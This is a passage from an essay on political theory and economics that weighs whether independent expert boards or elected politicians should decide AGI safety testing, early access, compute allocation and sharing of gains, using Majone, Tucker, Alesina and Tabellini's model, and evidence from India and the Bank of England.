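Majone thinks legislatures may give efficiency policies to independent bodies but should leave redistribution to majorities. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, set out his reasoning before criticising it. In his theory, regulation corrects market failures, so it aims at Pareto improvements, which make some people better off and nobody worse off. Politicians who need a majority would do this badly because they would bend policy toward what their own voters want now, at the expense of the minority and of their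 voters' long-term interests. For example, a government that relaxed milk testing to please dairy farmers before an election would hurt people who drink milk, and the farmers too once customers stopped trusting the product.

Redistribution makes somebody worse off, so experts cannot look for an outcome that benefits everyone. Majone adds that a legislature can transfer its powers to an independent body but not its legitimacy. The body has to earn acceptance in other ways, such as giving reasons for its decisions and meeting a narrow objective that outsiders can check. A water regulator can show that rivers are cleaner. An official who moved $1,000 from one household to another could prove that the money arrived, but that would not establish his right to take it.

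Majone also thinks a political community can legitimately balance efficiency against equity only if it is fairly homogeneous. He used this argument against a European welfare policy. He noted that Eurobarometer surveys had long shown that most citizens opposed integrating health and social security, and that support for a common social policy had fallen in the richer member states since 1989. An international body that shared out AGI profits would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form.

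### Why the line blurs

Follesdal and Hix accept that a policy with no losers could be left to an independent body, but they doubt that many such policies exist. They replace Majone's two categories with a continuum from efficient to redistributive policies. Court rulings on property and safety standards for consumer products are at the efficient end, because few answers are correct once legislators have fixed the law. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most European market regulation, which may enlarge the economy but hurts firms that relied on a protected home market and factories that have to cut their emissions. European Union spending is at the redistributive end, because farmers, depressed regions and research scientists receive large sums from a very dispersed group of taxpayers.

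AGI decisions fall at different points on this continuum. Checking whether a system would help someone sabotage a power grid is a lot like checking that food is safe. Dividing public compute belongs nearer the spending end, even though it looks technical, because a few research groups and start-ups receive large benefits at taxpayers' expense, like the scientists in Follesdal and Hix's example.

Majone's 1998 paper suggests a reply, because it recognizes that regulators' decisions affect other fields. An environmental rule may eliminate jobs, and a merger ruling may interfere with industrial policy. When these effects are significant, he wrote, they create conflicts of value that only elected politicians should resolve. He would therefore give the regulator a narrow objective and give politicians a public procedure for overruling it, neither too easy nor too hard to use, like the German minister's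 power over mergers. Nobody then has to sort policies in advance into pure efficiency and pure redistribution, because the regulator pursues efficiency and politicians step in when the distributive effects of a case become too large.

I think this is Majone's best reply, but it works better for mergers than for AGI access.

A ministerial override is less useful to forty small accountancy practices whose rival gets a head start than to two firms that lose a merger ruling. The two firms know about the ruling and can afford to petition a minister, but the practices may not find out about the head start until their clients leave, and the 180 days may be over before a minister has taken advice. An override also does little to constrain a body whose whole task is distributive, because the minister would have to either overrule it constantly or leave the choice to it.

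Majone's two categories therefore fail, but part of his reasoning still holds. An independent body can defend the losses it causes if it was applying a standard that the legislature set and that it would apply to anyone, but not if it chose the losers itself. Suppose the access board blocks a system that helps people make pathogens. A drug company that wanted the system loses money, but the board didn't weigh the company's interests against anyone else's. If the board instead gives a safe system to hospitals on day 1 and to drug companies on day 90, it has weighed the hospitals' interests against the companies'. The size of the loss still matters in both cases, since a central bank that follows its mandate can put people out of work.

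### Blinder's case for delegating more

The economist Alan Blinder has gone furthest toward the opposite view. *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) describes a doubt that bothered him as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He used to defend the bank's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes well before the benefit. But much of this is also true of tax policy, which Congress keeps for itself. He first wondered whether central banks should lose their independence, and then whether other fields should gain it.

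Blinder proposed three considerations for choosing whether experts or politicians should make a decision. Experts have a stronger claim when the decision depends more on technical knowledge than on values, and when it needs a long time horizon. The third consideration is whether a policy affects most people in similar ways or helps and hurts identifiable groups. Interest groups do the most damage when particular groups stand to gain or lose, which favours experts, but these decisions also need the most judgement about who should win, which favours politicians. Blinder called this "a genuine dilemma" and did not resolve it.

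To show how more delegation might work, he sketched an independent federal tax authority, "without necessarily advocating such a change". The president would appoint its heads for fixed terms. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage things like saving and home ownership, and what distributional goals to pursue. The authority would then design the details, either under limited powers of its own or as a package that Congress would accept or reject as a whole. Alesina and Tabellini note that the Business Council of Australia proposed an independent tax agency in 1999.

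Blinder is closer to Majone than the proposal suggests. He wrote that experts can estimate whether a lower tax on capital gains would raise investment, but that legislators should decide whether to adopt it if it would also favour the wealthy. Unlike Majone, he thinks experts could write the tax code once Congress has set its goals, although many clauses would still create winners and losers.

Blinder (2026), in *Worlds Apart*, gives a good reason to distrust politicians with the details. He imagines a tax break that gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The country loses $10 million overall, but the losers barely notice and the winners thank politicians with campaign contributions. A minister could hand out early access to AGI in the same way. This is a reason to keep ministers out of decisions on individual applications, but it does not show that unelected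 officials should write the rule that ranks the applicants. Blinder himself would leave the ultimate goals to elected politicians.

The closest precedent he offers for AGI is the commission that chose which American military bases to close. Closures hurt particular towns badly, and Congress had struggled to agree on them. It let an unelected, nonpartisan commission draw up the list, but kept the power to reject the whole list in a single vote.

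### Tucker's conditions

Tucker shares Blinder's concern with commitment but thinks it would justify too much delegation. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone cannot justify independence, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. Independence also makes promises credible. But governments have trouble keeping promises in every field, so a test based on commitment alone could send nearly everything to independent agencies. Tucker cites Blinder's essay as a tantalising proposal of this kind.

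His book therefore says that a legislature should delegate to an independent agency "only if" all seven of his conditions are met, and after wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions. Four of them matter most for AGI.

The legislature must be able to specify the goal, and outsiders must be able to monitor progress toward it. In Tucker's account, independent officials keep their promises because they want a reputation for doing the job well. If nobody can tell whether they have done it, their reputations don't restrain them. A vague goal also leaves the agency to invent the policy. Tucker's *Unelected Power* lecture slides (Columbia University, 2018) give the example of America's communications regulator, which must provide a "fair, efficient, and equitable distribution" of radio services. He wants the legislature to rank multiple goals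 strictly, so that officials do not trade one against another.

Society's preferences about the purpose must also be reasonably stable, and they must concern a major social cost. Independence protects a goal from the next election, which is useful if nearly everyone shares the goal. But if half the country rejects it, they can win an election and the policy still won't change. Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy. Nobody seriously campaigns for more financial crises, while support for environmental policy is fractured.

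Delegation to an unelected body is justified only if there is a problem of credible commitment, meaning that politicians would be tempted to break a promise. Otherwise a ministry with good advisers could do the same job, and the public would give up control without gaining anything.

Finally, the agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of such choices. He also thinks central banks should not try to steer the allocation of credit. Steering credit is probably the nearest existing parallel to an independent body dividing up compute.

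His direct argument for this last condition is thin, since he says citizens know the answer instinctively. His better argument is about what happens when independent bodies fail. Voters can throw out a bad government without turning against democracy itself, but they cannot throw out independent officials, so anger at those officials may turn into distrust of the whole system. This risk would be especially high for a body that had openly made some groups poorer.

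Tucker separates failures that a legislature can fix by redrafting an agency's mandate from those it cannot. He thought the objectives of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, were too vague for such an insulated agency, but Congress could rewrite them. If the task itself is a big distributive choice, redrafting won't help and elected politicians have to take it back. He also thinks the public is worse off when politicians keep a task that could meet the conditions for delegation.

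The conditions are strict enough to raise doubts about whether all of them are necessary. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) calls them demanding. The blog Money and Banking, which broadly supports Tucker, found that the Federal Reserve fell short because its goals have no order of priority and its tools for financial stability were still in development. The blog still found the case for the Fed's independence compelling. A legislature that treated every shortfall as disqualifying would have to abolish institutions that Tucker wants to keep, so it makes more sense to ask whether a shortfall can be repaired.

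### Results for the AGI decisions

The table applies the four conditions to the decisions involved in deploying AGI. For contrast, it includes safety testing, which means deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release or a user is too dangerous to be allowed to use it. The access row covers only the board's choice among safe users.

| Decision | Goal that outsiders can check | Settled preferences | Commitment problem | No big choice on distribution, values or power |
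|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Pass, if legislators set the acceptable risk | Pass for severe harms | Pass | Pass, if one standard applies to everyone |
| Early access among safe users | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Dividing public compute between groups | Fail | Fail | Weak | Fail, if the programme is large |
| Sharing the financial gains | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Order of automation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

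Safety testing is the only decision that could meet all four conditions, and the legislature would first have to set the standard. Tucker wants politicians to approve a standard of resilience for the financial system before regulators enforce it. An AGI statute could similarly require testers to block a system if untrained volunteers can use it to complete specified steps toward making a pathogen. Outside experts could check how the testers ran such trials. They would find it harder to check whether the public was safer, because catastrophes are rare and ten years without one would prove little. Some results would also have to stay secret, a problem that *Money and Banking* notes in bank supervision.

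A statute that asked the board for "fair and beneficial" early access would repeat the radio formula. Legislators could make the goal checkable by ordering a lottery among safe applicants, but then they would have made the distributive choice themselves. For compute, no common measure covers every group, so legislators would again have to set the shares.

Sharing the gains passes this condition. A legislature could tell a body to keep the Gini coefficient for household income below 0.30, and anyone with the right data could check the result. But a clear goal is not enough, because the body would still choose whose taxes to raise. The order of automation fails the condition. If a legislature asked for an "orderly transition", nobody could tell whether the body had delivered one, since economists still can't isolate AI's effect on jobs.

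Nearly all the decisions involve a commitment problem. A minister might approve a popular system before an election without proper safety testing, and a developer who expected that would have less reason to spend money on safety. Ministers could also favour local firms when granting early access, or raise taxes on AGI profits once investors had paid for the system. A trainee radiologist might choose the profession because the government promised to delay automation, and the next government might drop that promise. The commitment problem is weakest for compute, since a university that needs three years of computing time can sign a three-year contract with an ordinary ministry. These results support Tucker's complaint about Blinder's reasoning, because if commitment were the only test, an independent body could end up setting the tax on AI profits.

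Tucker's three remaining conditions are hard to meet even for safety testing. People must confidently expect the agency's instruments to work, and there must be a community of experts outside the agency. The legislature must be able to oversee the agency, and society must be able to give its officials the prestige that keeps them to their task. Nobody has regulated AGI before, so confidence in the tests should be low at first, and outside experts are a poor check if most of them work for the developers. Legislators can fix both problems by paying for independent research and reviewing the board's powers as evidence comes in.

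### Whether public preferences are settled

Safety testing for severe harms meets this condition, since no party wants attacks on power grids to be easier. But people who oppose such attacks may still disagree about how many months of delay to accept for a small reduction in risk.

Agreement on distribution is much harder to find. The US government dropped its official weight for poorer people's dollars after a change of president, and a hospital would surely have arranged Google's queue for Argon differently. Patients who want cheap diagnoses also have different interests in automation from the radiologists who now do the diagnosing.

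People who disagree about all this might still agree on who should decide. A 2017 online experiment tested such preferences on 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person chose between two ways of making policy on one of five issues. The options varied at random in who designed the policy, who took the final decision and who carried it out. People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. They were also about 9 points more likely to choose it if experts, rather than a parliamentary committee, carried the policy out. For the final decision, replacing parliament with experts made no significant difference, while replacing it with a referendum added about 5 points.

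The effect of involving experts depended on the issue. On climate change, experts gained 18 points each for design and implementation, and 7.5 for the final decision. On taxes, wages and pensions, they gained only 5 points for design and had no significant effect at the decision stage. Poland was the only country where people clearly preferred parliament to take the decision, by 8 points.

These results give little support to Tucker's claim about what citizens instinctively know. If people strongly objected to experts making distributive choices, they should have disliked expert decisions on taxes and pensions. But the experiment is a weak test. Only about 1,500 people considered each issue, so it could have missed a modest aversion. It also didn't specify outcomes, and people who support an expert committee in principle may support it less after it raises their taxes.

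Support for experts may also reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of experts. Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Attitudes in established democracies show there is still a place for independent experts in politics*, trace this support to distrust of representative institutions, combined with a belief in democracy as a system. People who want experts for this reason might change their minds under better politicians. Follesdal and Hix add that voters form many of their preferences by listening to parties argue, so a lack of public disagreement is poor evidence of consent until parties have fought an election over who should get AGI first.

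### Distribution, values and power

Safety testing passes the last condition if the board holds every system to the same standard and the legislature has already chosen how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. The test's design matters because, on Money and Banking's reading, Tucker wants to limit even unintended distributive effects. If a test took a year and only the largest developers could afford it, the board would be shaping the market as well as checking for danger.

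Deciding which safe users get early access fails the test for delegation because a head start moves clients, and so money, between firms. It can also fail because of its effect on political power. If the board let the interior ministry use a new system 180 days before journalists and opposition parties, that might shift political power without making anyone richer. Tucker's condition covers such shifts, but the distributive bar alone does not.

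Whether delegating the allocation of compute passes depends on scale. Peer reviewers who share out one supercomputer, such as Nexus, are not making a big choice by the standards of a national budget, but a board that divided most of a country's public compute among scientists, hospitals, start-ups and government departments probably would be. Delegating the distribution of financial gains fails most clearly, because it would work through taxes and benefits, which are Tucker's own examples. A body that set the order of automation would decide whether translators or lorry drivers lost their work first, which would require judging whose livelihood mattered more.

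## Testing the claim in a formal model

The case against letting unelected officials make distributive choices rests partly on predictions about how people behave in office, and a formal model can test whether those predictions are consistent. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alesina and Tabellini model whether voters should give a task to an elected politician or an unelected official. They find that voters do better giving redistributive tasks to the official if they can instruct him to divide things fairly. This counts against a blanket ban on unelected officials making distributive choices.

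### Two reasons to work hard

In the model, a policymaker produces a result, *y*, which is the sum of his ability, *θ*, and his effort, *a*:

y = θ + a

Voters see the result but can't tell how much of it came from ability and how much from effort. Ability follows a bell curve, and the policymaker doesn't know his own until he has done the job. Effort is unpleasant, and each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last. Suppose effort a reduces his utility by a²/2, and ability has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

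The official wants observers, such as future employers, to think he is able. They estimate his ability by taking the result and subtracting the effort they expect from him. If he works one unit harder than they expect, they overestimate his ability by one unit. An extra unit of effort is always worth 1 to him, and when his effort is *a* it costs him *a*, so he stops at an effort of 1. Observers expect this, so his effort doesn't raise their estimate of his ability. He still makes the effort because if he worked less, they would mistake the poorer result for lower ability.

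The politician wants to be re-elected. Voters keep him if his result is at least as good as they would expect from a challenger of average ability, who would make the effort *aᵉ* that they expect of anyone in office. He therefore wins if

θ ≥ 1 + aᵉ − a

An extra unit of effort raises his chance of winning by the height of the bell curve at this threshold. In equilibrium voters guess his effort correctly, so the threshold is mean ability, where the height is

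1 / (0.5 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.80

His effort is therefore 0.80. He works less than the official because a landslide is worth no more to him than a narrow win.

This gap depends on the values assumed in the model. If the standard deviation of ability were below about 0.4, the politician would work harder than the official, because more elections would be close enough for effort to decide them. If chance affected results as much as differences in ability do, the official's effort would fall to 0.50 and the politician's to 0.56. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials suit tasks at which people's abilities vary widely, which are often the difficult ones, but that poor monitoring alone is not a reason to prefer either officials or politicians.

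Running the access board would be difficult, which favours giving the job to an unelected official. But outsiders would struggle to tell the official's skill from luck, because a powerful new system might transform hospitals even if the board made bad choices about which ones got access. The official would therefore have less reason to work hard.

### Dividing a cake

Alesina and Tabellini then treat the result as a cake that three voters share. The official's effort stays at 1, because observers still judge him by the size of the cake and ignore how he divides it. Alesina and Tabellini call him "fair" if his instructions require equal shares, and "unfair" if he has no such instructions and divides the cake arbitrarily.

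The politician needs only two votes, so he gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The two expect to keep getting half if he stays. They don't know whom a challenger would favour, so on average they expect a third from him. They therefore re-elect the incumbent if

y/2 ≥ (1 + aᵉ)/3

He can now win with a cake only two-thirds as big as the one voters expect from a challenger. Repeating the earlier steps gives

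a = n((2 − a)/3)

where *n* is the height of the bell curve at the value in brackets. The solution is an effort of about 0.49. His chance of re-election rises from 50 to 84 percent, so the power to divide the cake lets him work less and win more often.

This result holds only if voters know less about the challenger's plans than about the incumbent's. If a challenger could convince the same two voters that he would also give them half each, the incumbent's effort would return to 0.80. Alesina and Tabellini think the asymmetry is realistic because an incumbent has already shown whom he favours.

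### What a voter would choose

Suppose a voter has to choose a policymaker before learning which of the three voters he will be. The table shows his expected utility when the policymaker has average ability. The unfair official is an extreme case, giving the whole cake to one voter. With linear utility, a voter cares only about the average size of his slice. With square-root utility, he dislikes risk because he needs four times as much cake to be twice as well off.

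| Who divides the cake | Size of cake | Slices | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair official | 2.00 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Politician | 1.49 | 0.74, 0.74, 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Unfair official | 2.00 | 2.00, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The fair official ranks first in both columns, tied with the unfair official under linear utility. A risk-neutral voter has no reason to care how an official divides the cake, and prefers either official to the politician because their cake is bigger. The unfair official ranks below the politician only when voters are risk-averse enough. The ranking flips at an elasticity of about 0.3 on the scale used for distributional weights, where square-root utility is 0.5.

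The square-root column uses 0.49 for the politician's effort, the value Alesina and Tabellini's equation gives for linear utility. Voters who dislike risk might also fear that a challenger would leave them out, and so demand less of the incumbent. His effort would then fall to about 0.27 and a voter's expected utility to 0.53, which is still higher than the 0.47 a voter would expect under the unfair official.

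The unfair official does badly partly because he divides the cake so unequally. If he gave half the cake to each of two voters picked at random, expected utility would be 0.67, above the politician's 0.58. An official without instructions is therefore worse than a politician only if he leaves out more people than a politician would, or if his cake is smaller.

Alesina and Tabellini state the general result in Proposition 2: the possibility of redistribution gives the incumbent an advantage and reduces the politician's equilibrium effort, but does not affect the official's effort. If voters are risk-neutral and officials are fair, voters always strictly prefer officials in advance. If voters are risk-averse, that can count for or against the official, depending on how easily his instructions can make him treat every voter fairly.

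"Always" is too strong, because the claim depends on Alesina and Tabellini's assumption that winning office is worth as much to a politician as a reputation for talent is to an official. In the example, if office were worth more than about three times as much as that reputation, the politician would work harder than the official even while dividing the cake, and risk-neutral voters would prefer him.

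Proposition 2 does not, in principle, bar officials from redistributing. Whether the task suits them depends on whether anyone can write a fair division into it, and Alesina and Tabellini became more optimistic about that over time. The first version of their paper (2003) listed purely redistributive policies among the tasks for politicians. They thought it would often be too hard to describe a precise division in advance, and that observers could judge an official's talent from the size of the cake but not easily from how he cut it. They also pointed out that once voters learned which of them a politician would favour, the favoured majority would want to take the task away from the official. In the next version (2004), they still found an unfair official more plausible than a fair one, and thought it risky to remove welfare policy from politics. By 2007, although their equations for dividing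 the cake had hardly changed, they were citing an Indian commission as evidence that officials can divide money well.

### Why politicians keep these tasks anyway

Legislatures almost never let independent officials set taxes or benefits. The model explains this by politicians' self-interest, although supporters of the distributive bar could treat it as accumulated wisdom. A politician who keeps control of distribution has an 84 percent chance of re-election with an effort of 0.49, while one who gives it up and does some other job has a 50 percent chance with an effort of 0.80. He would keep control even if every voter would be better off with a fair official.

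In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) develop this argument with a model in which a politician chooses which of two tasks to delegate to an official. He always keeps the redistributive one. He also tends to keep tasks that bring in campaign contributions, and is more willing to delegate risky ones because the official can take the blame if something goes wrong. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that these motives have little to do with which tasks society should delegate.

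Existing practice is therefore weak evidence about what is right. Politicians would keep control of tax policy whether or not officials would handle it better, so their keeping it doesn't show which group would do better. Decisions to delegate are also weak evidence, since a legislature might hand safety testing to an independent board mainly to avoid blame for a disaster.

Politicians would probably want to keep control over who gets early access to AGI. Alesina and Tabellini expect them to hold on to policies over which several lobbies compete, such as trade protection, because they can play the lobbies off against each other. If one lobby is strong enough to dictate terms, politicians gain little by keeping control and may delegate it. Banks, law firms, hospitals and drug companies would all want a new AGI system first, so a minister who decided the order of access would have many potential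 donors.

### India's two commissions

India offers a rare comparison because a body of experts and a more political body divided money among the same states at the same time. *Partisan Politics and Intergovernmental Transfers in India* (Khemani 2003) studies 15 major states from 1972 to 1995. The Finance Commission, whose technical experts are appointed every five years, has constitutional authority to decide how states share central tax revenue and certain grants. The Planning Commission, which had no such authority, managed grants and loans for state development plans. A national council chaired by the head of the national government largely set the Planning Commission's criteria. Plan grants and the Finance Commission's transfers together provided about 30 percent of the states' revenue.

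States governed by the party in power nationally, or by its allies, got significantly more in plan grants and loans. They got even more where the national ruling party held few of the state's seats in the national parliament and so had more to win. But allied states received significantly less in Finance Commission transfers.

Alesina and Tabellini cite Khemani's work as evidence that the expert commission followed equity objectives more closely. But a perfectly neutral commission would show no partisan pattern once the analysis had fully accounted for need, and the Finance Commission's transfers strongly favored states run by the opposition. Khemani calls this surprising and suggests a harmless explanation. The commission's job was to give more to disadvantaged states, and opposition-run states may have been poorer because national politicians sent them less. Her conclusion that constitutional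 rules limited partisan influence still seems fair, but her results don't show that the experts divided the money correctly.

The experts' transfers did not offset the partisan effect of the plan money, which dominated when Khemani combined the two. Allied states where the ruling party held less than half of the state's seats in the national parliament got extra transfers worth 4 to 18 percent of the sample average. Srinivasan and Wallack (2022) add that the Planning Commission could in practice steer money and monitor its use even in fields the constitution reserved for the states. An access board could likewise divide its 100 units of compute by a careful formula while ministers sent other compute to favoured firms through a programme like Britain's Sovereign AI Unit.

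The Finance Commission also had an easier job than the access board would have. Governments can measure a state's income and population, and a rupee is worth the same to every state treasury. Nobody has comparable figures for what a hospital or a law firm would gain from a system that doesn't exist yet.

### Changing goals, losers and lobbies

In their companion paper on policymakers with several tasks, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) find that politicians are preferable when society's preferences are uncertain or compensating losers is important. They find unelected officials preferable when vested interests have large stakes or politicians would be short-sighted. The 2004 version contains the reasoning for each point.

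When voters' preferences are uncertain, politicians have an advantage over officials, because a law has to set an official's goal in advance. Suppose a legislature tells the access board to put medical research first, and a year later a wave of cyberattacks makes voters care more about defence. Observers would still judge the board by its medical results, so it would go on favouring medicine. A politician would switch at once to win votes. Alesina and Tabellini's remedy is to let politicians reset the official's goal, as the British government does when it gives the Bank of England an inflation target. This helps only if someone can state the new goal clearly.

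The need to compensate losers favours giving politicians the decision for a similar reason. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a highway that benefits most people but hurts the owners of the land it crosses. An official whose task is to build the best highway has no reason to pay the owners and may lack the authority to do so. A politician who wants their votes will offer a package that compensates them. But he also works less hard on the highway, because his re-election depends on other things too. The access board could probably choose early users more carefully than a minister would, but the minister could fund retraining for the translators who lost work as a result.

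Vested interests can be a reason to delegate. A lobby can legally contribute to a politician's campaign, but it can influence an unelected official only with bribes, which are illegal. Officials are therefore harder to influence where courts are strong, but they lose this advantage where corruption is widespread. Alesina and Tabellini think delegation suits the regulation of utilities, where a few suppliers have a great deal at stake and consumers' long-run interests are easy to identify. The AGI market looks much the same, with a handful of developers and millions of customers.

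The comparison with utilities has a weakness that matters more in AI than in most fields. Alesina and Tabellini mention in a footnote that companies can reward expert officials with well-paid jobs after they leave office. In their model, an official works hard to impress future employers, and for an AI expert those employers may well be the developers he regulates. His wish to impress them could then make him lenient as well as diligent. In a later draft, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) defended the assumption that observers judge officials by their assigned goals, arguing that an official who pursued his own ambitions instead would damage his reputation for integrity and meet resistance from his subordinates. That is plausible for a central banker whose record is public, but less so for a board member who quietly gives a developer's best customer a place in the queue. Banning officials from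 working for developers for some years after they leave office would help, though it would also deter some good candidates.

Politicians' short-sightedness is another reason to prefer unelected officials, who often serve longer than one electoral cycle and whose mistakes can hurt their reputations after they leave. Alesina and Tabellini cite a finding by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that American states with elected utility regulators have lower electricity prices. They suggest this could reflect short-sightedness, if the low prices mean less investment. But they add that an independent watchdog may be enough, because voters who learn the long-term drawbacks of a policy can judge the politician better. If the main worry about early access is that ministers would ignore its later effects, a board that published forecasts might solve much of the problem without making any decisions itself.

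The kind of conflict also matters. In the 2004 version, Alesina and Tabellini preferred officials when a narrow group's interests clash with everyone else's, and politicians when a policy has far-reaching redistributive effects and can't be chosen on efficiency alone. By that standard, an official should decide whether one developer may sell exclusive access to one bank, while a politician should decide how much to tax the profits from AGI, and perhaps also how to split compute between scientists and hospitals.

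Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), reach a similarly mixed result from different assumptions. Officials in their model want to leave a legacy as well as stay in office, and may not share the public's preferences. They call officials who face re-election "politicians" and those who don't "judges". Politicians who badly want to stay in office do what is popular, even when they know something else would be better. Judges don't have to, but voters can't remove a judge whose preferences differ from theirs. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should make highly technical decisions, because judges have more reason to find out which option is best. Judges are also better when the majority is very likely to oppress a minority, but politicians may do better when that risk is moderate.

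Maskin and Tirole also suggest that politicians rather than judges should make decisions that are important enough, because a politician who cares about his legacy will then do what he thinks is right even if he loses votes. This gives some support to the distributive bar's focus on large choices. But early access to AGI would be both important and technical, and their results favour politicians on the first ground and judges on the second.

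### Whether a fair division of AGI can be written down

A fair division of a cake among three identical voters gives each a third. The access board's applicants are not identical, so its statute would have to specify what they should have equal amounts of. The three regions yield $5 million, $4 million and $3 million per unit of compute. Dividing the 100 units equally would give each region about 33. Equalizing their gains at $128 million each would give about 26 units to the richest region, 32 to the middle one and 43 to the poorest. The poorest region therefore gets almost 10 more units under equal gains than under equal units.

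A legislature could write either rule into law. Dividing units equally would require almost no judgement from the board. Equalising gains would require it to estimate yields, which is technical work, but every region would then have a reason to understate its yield to get more units. So an official could allocate compute fairly, provided that legislators choose the formula and define who counts as an applicant. Without that definition, a university could double its share by applying as two institutes.

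Early access is harder to divide, because much of its value to a business comes from rivals not having it. Giving every safe applicant the system on the same day treats them equally, and anyone can check that it was done, but nobody gets a head start. That may be the best rule for trading firms, since one firm's head start mostly takes profits from the others. It would be a poor rule if computing capacity could support only a few users at first, or if giving hospitals access before law firms would save lives.

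A lottery among safe applicants would also be easy to write down, and it would give each applicant the same chance. But if one of three applicants wins everything, a risk-averse voter has an expected utility of 0.47, exactly the same as under the extreme unfair official. The lottery is fair in the sense that it protects him from favouritism, but not in the sense of protecting him from the risk of getting nothing. Legislators could reduce that risk by admitting many winners for short periods, or by moving the losers of one draw to the front of the next. Rotation would work badly, though, if the first winner could use its turn to capture the market permanently.

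A rule that ranks users by need would be the hardest to specify. The board would have to weigh a cancer ward's need for the system against a power company's, and nobody would have known what the system could do when the legislature passed the law. An instruction to give access "where it does most good" would leave that comparison to the board, which would then be deciding for itself how to divide access, even if it acted in good faith. Its members might still leave out fewer people than a minister would, but the statute wouldn't guarantee voters that.

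The model therefore supports delegating the allocation of compute under a fixed formula, and of early access under a simple rule such as simultaneous release or a lottery with many winners. It gives much weaker support to a board that ranks safe users by its own judgement. Safety testing is mostly a different kind of task, since a board that checks every system against one standard is not dividing a limited benefit among competing groups.

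### What the model leaves out

Alesina and Tabellini draw politicians and officials from the same pool of talent. This favours politicians, because a board could recruit specialists who would never run for office. In the 2007 model, neither group cares about the policy itself, which favours officials. A real expert might believe that science matters more than small business and divide compute accordingly, without any thought of his career.

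The voters in the model also start with equal chances of being left out. In many countries, people can guess whether they belong to the group that politicians will ignore. Those who expect to be ignored would have more reason than an average voter to want a fair official, and the majority would have less reason to give them one.

The model also allows only one policymaker at a time, so it can't show how a board would behave if a legislature set its formula and reviewed its decisions. In the 2003 version, Alesina and Tabellini suggested such a split, with elected bodies setting the redistributive criteria and independent agencies finding the least wasteful way to meet them.

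The model's most important omission is legitimacy. A voter in the model cares about how large a share he gets, not about who decides it. Majone and Tucker care about both, so the model can't refute their argument that only people whom voters can remove have the right to make some choices. It does weaken the separate claim that voters would get worse results from unelected officials. For example, a small accountancy firm that has to wait 90 days for a new system loses the same clients whether a minister or a board made that decision.

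## Deciding how large a distributive effect is too large

A strict bar on distributive choices would abolish nearly every independent body, so the bar can only cover large distributive choices, and a legislator needs some measure of "large" to apply it. Possible measures can be tested on several existing independent bodies that move great sums of money or decide who gets a scarce good.

### Dietsch's dilemma

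Even an ordinary interest-rate decision moves money between lenders and borrowers. If prices rise by 4 percent in a year instead of 2, a family with a £200,000 fixed-rate mortgage owes nearly £4,000 less in real terms, at its lender's expense. An essay in Phenomenal World (2021) argues that central banks protect the interests of creditors over those of debtors.

Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues that central banks present a dilemma because monetary policy now has significant distributive consequences. A legislature that barred independent agencies from making distributional trade-offs would have to end the banks' independence and lose the credibility that comes with it. If the legislature instead kept the banks independent and left the consequences unchecked, unelected officials would shift wealth without anyone's permission, and the banks would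 lose legitimacy. Dietsch finds both outcomes equally undesirable and proposes three institutional arrangements to avoid them.

A defender of central banks can reasonably reply that a bank with one instrument doesn't choose between groups, because the government sets an inflation target, one interest rate will meet it, and the gains and losses follow. But if the bank can meet the target either by cutting rates or by buying assets, and the two enrich different people, it is making a distributive choice.

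Another option is to let ministers set interest rates again. They did so in Britain until 1997, and anyone who thinks that worked well enough faces no dilemma. For everyone else, much depends on how large the distributive effects are, since Tucker's condition rules out delegation only for "big" distributive choices.

### What monetary easing did for British households

After 2007 the Bank of England cut its main interest rate to 0.5 percent and bought £375 billion of financial assets, a policy known as quantitative easing. In *The distributional impact of monetary policy easing in the UK*, Bunn, Pugh and Yeates (2018), all Bank staff, estimated who gained. They applied existing estimates of the policy's effect on jobs, wages and prices to a survey that followed the same households over several years. They then compared each household's position in 2012–14 with where it would have been if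 the Bank had held rates constant and bought nothing.

The least wealthy tenth of households gained about £3,000 in wealth on average, and the wealthiest tenth about £350,000. But households in the bottom half gained more in proportion to what they already had. The Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.612 and would have been 0.630 without the easing, so by this measure the policy slightly reduced wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient for income hardly changed.

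A size test therefore has to specify whether it measures pounds or proportions, because the same policy can look enormous in pounds and mildly egalitarian in proportions. It also has to specify what counts as a gain. Much of the £350,000 was a rise in the measured value of houses and pensions, but a pension that is worth more on paper because interest rates fell usually pays the same income as before. House and share prices also fell in real terms over the period, so the easing mostly spared rich households part of a loss.

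Some people did lose. Households headed by someone under 40 gained about 10 percent of their income each year, while those headed by someone over 65 lost about 3 percent. About a third of all households lost £500 or more through lower net interest income. That share falls to 24 percent when wages, jobs and financial assets are included, and to 4 percent when houses and pensions are added. The person most likely to lose was a retired tenant with bank savings and few other assets. The German constitutional court also considered losses to savers of this kind in its 2020 ruling on European Central Bank purchases.

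*Has monetary policy made you happier?*, a later paper by Bunn, Haldane and Pugh, estimated effects on well-being and found benefits across most of the household distribution. The benefits were larger than the financial gains alone would suggest, partly because people value lower unemployment for reasons other than pay. Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. In the literature that Bunn, Pugh and Yeates review, the leading American study finds that tighter policy raises income inequality, but two others find that lower rates raise it.

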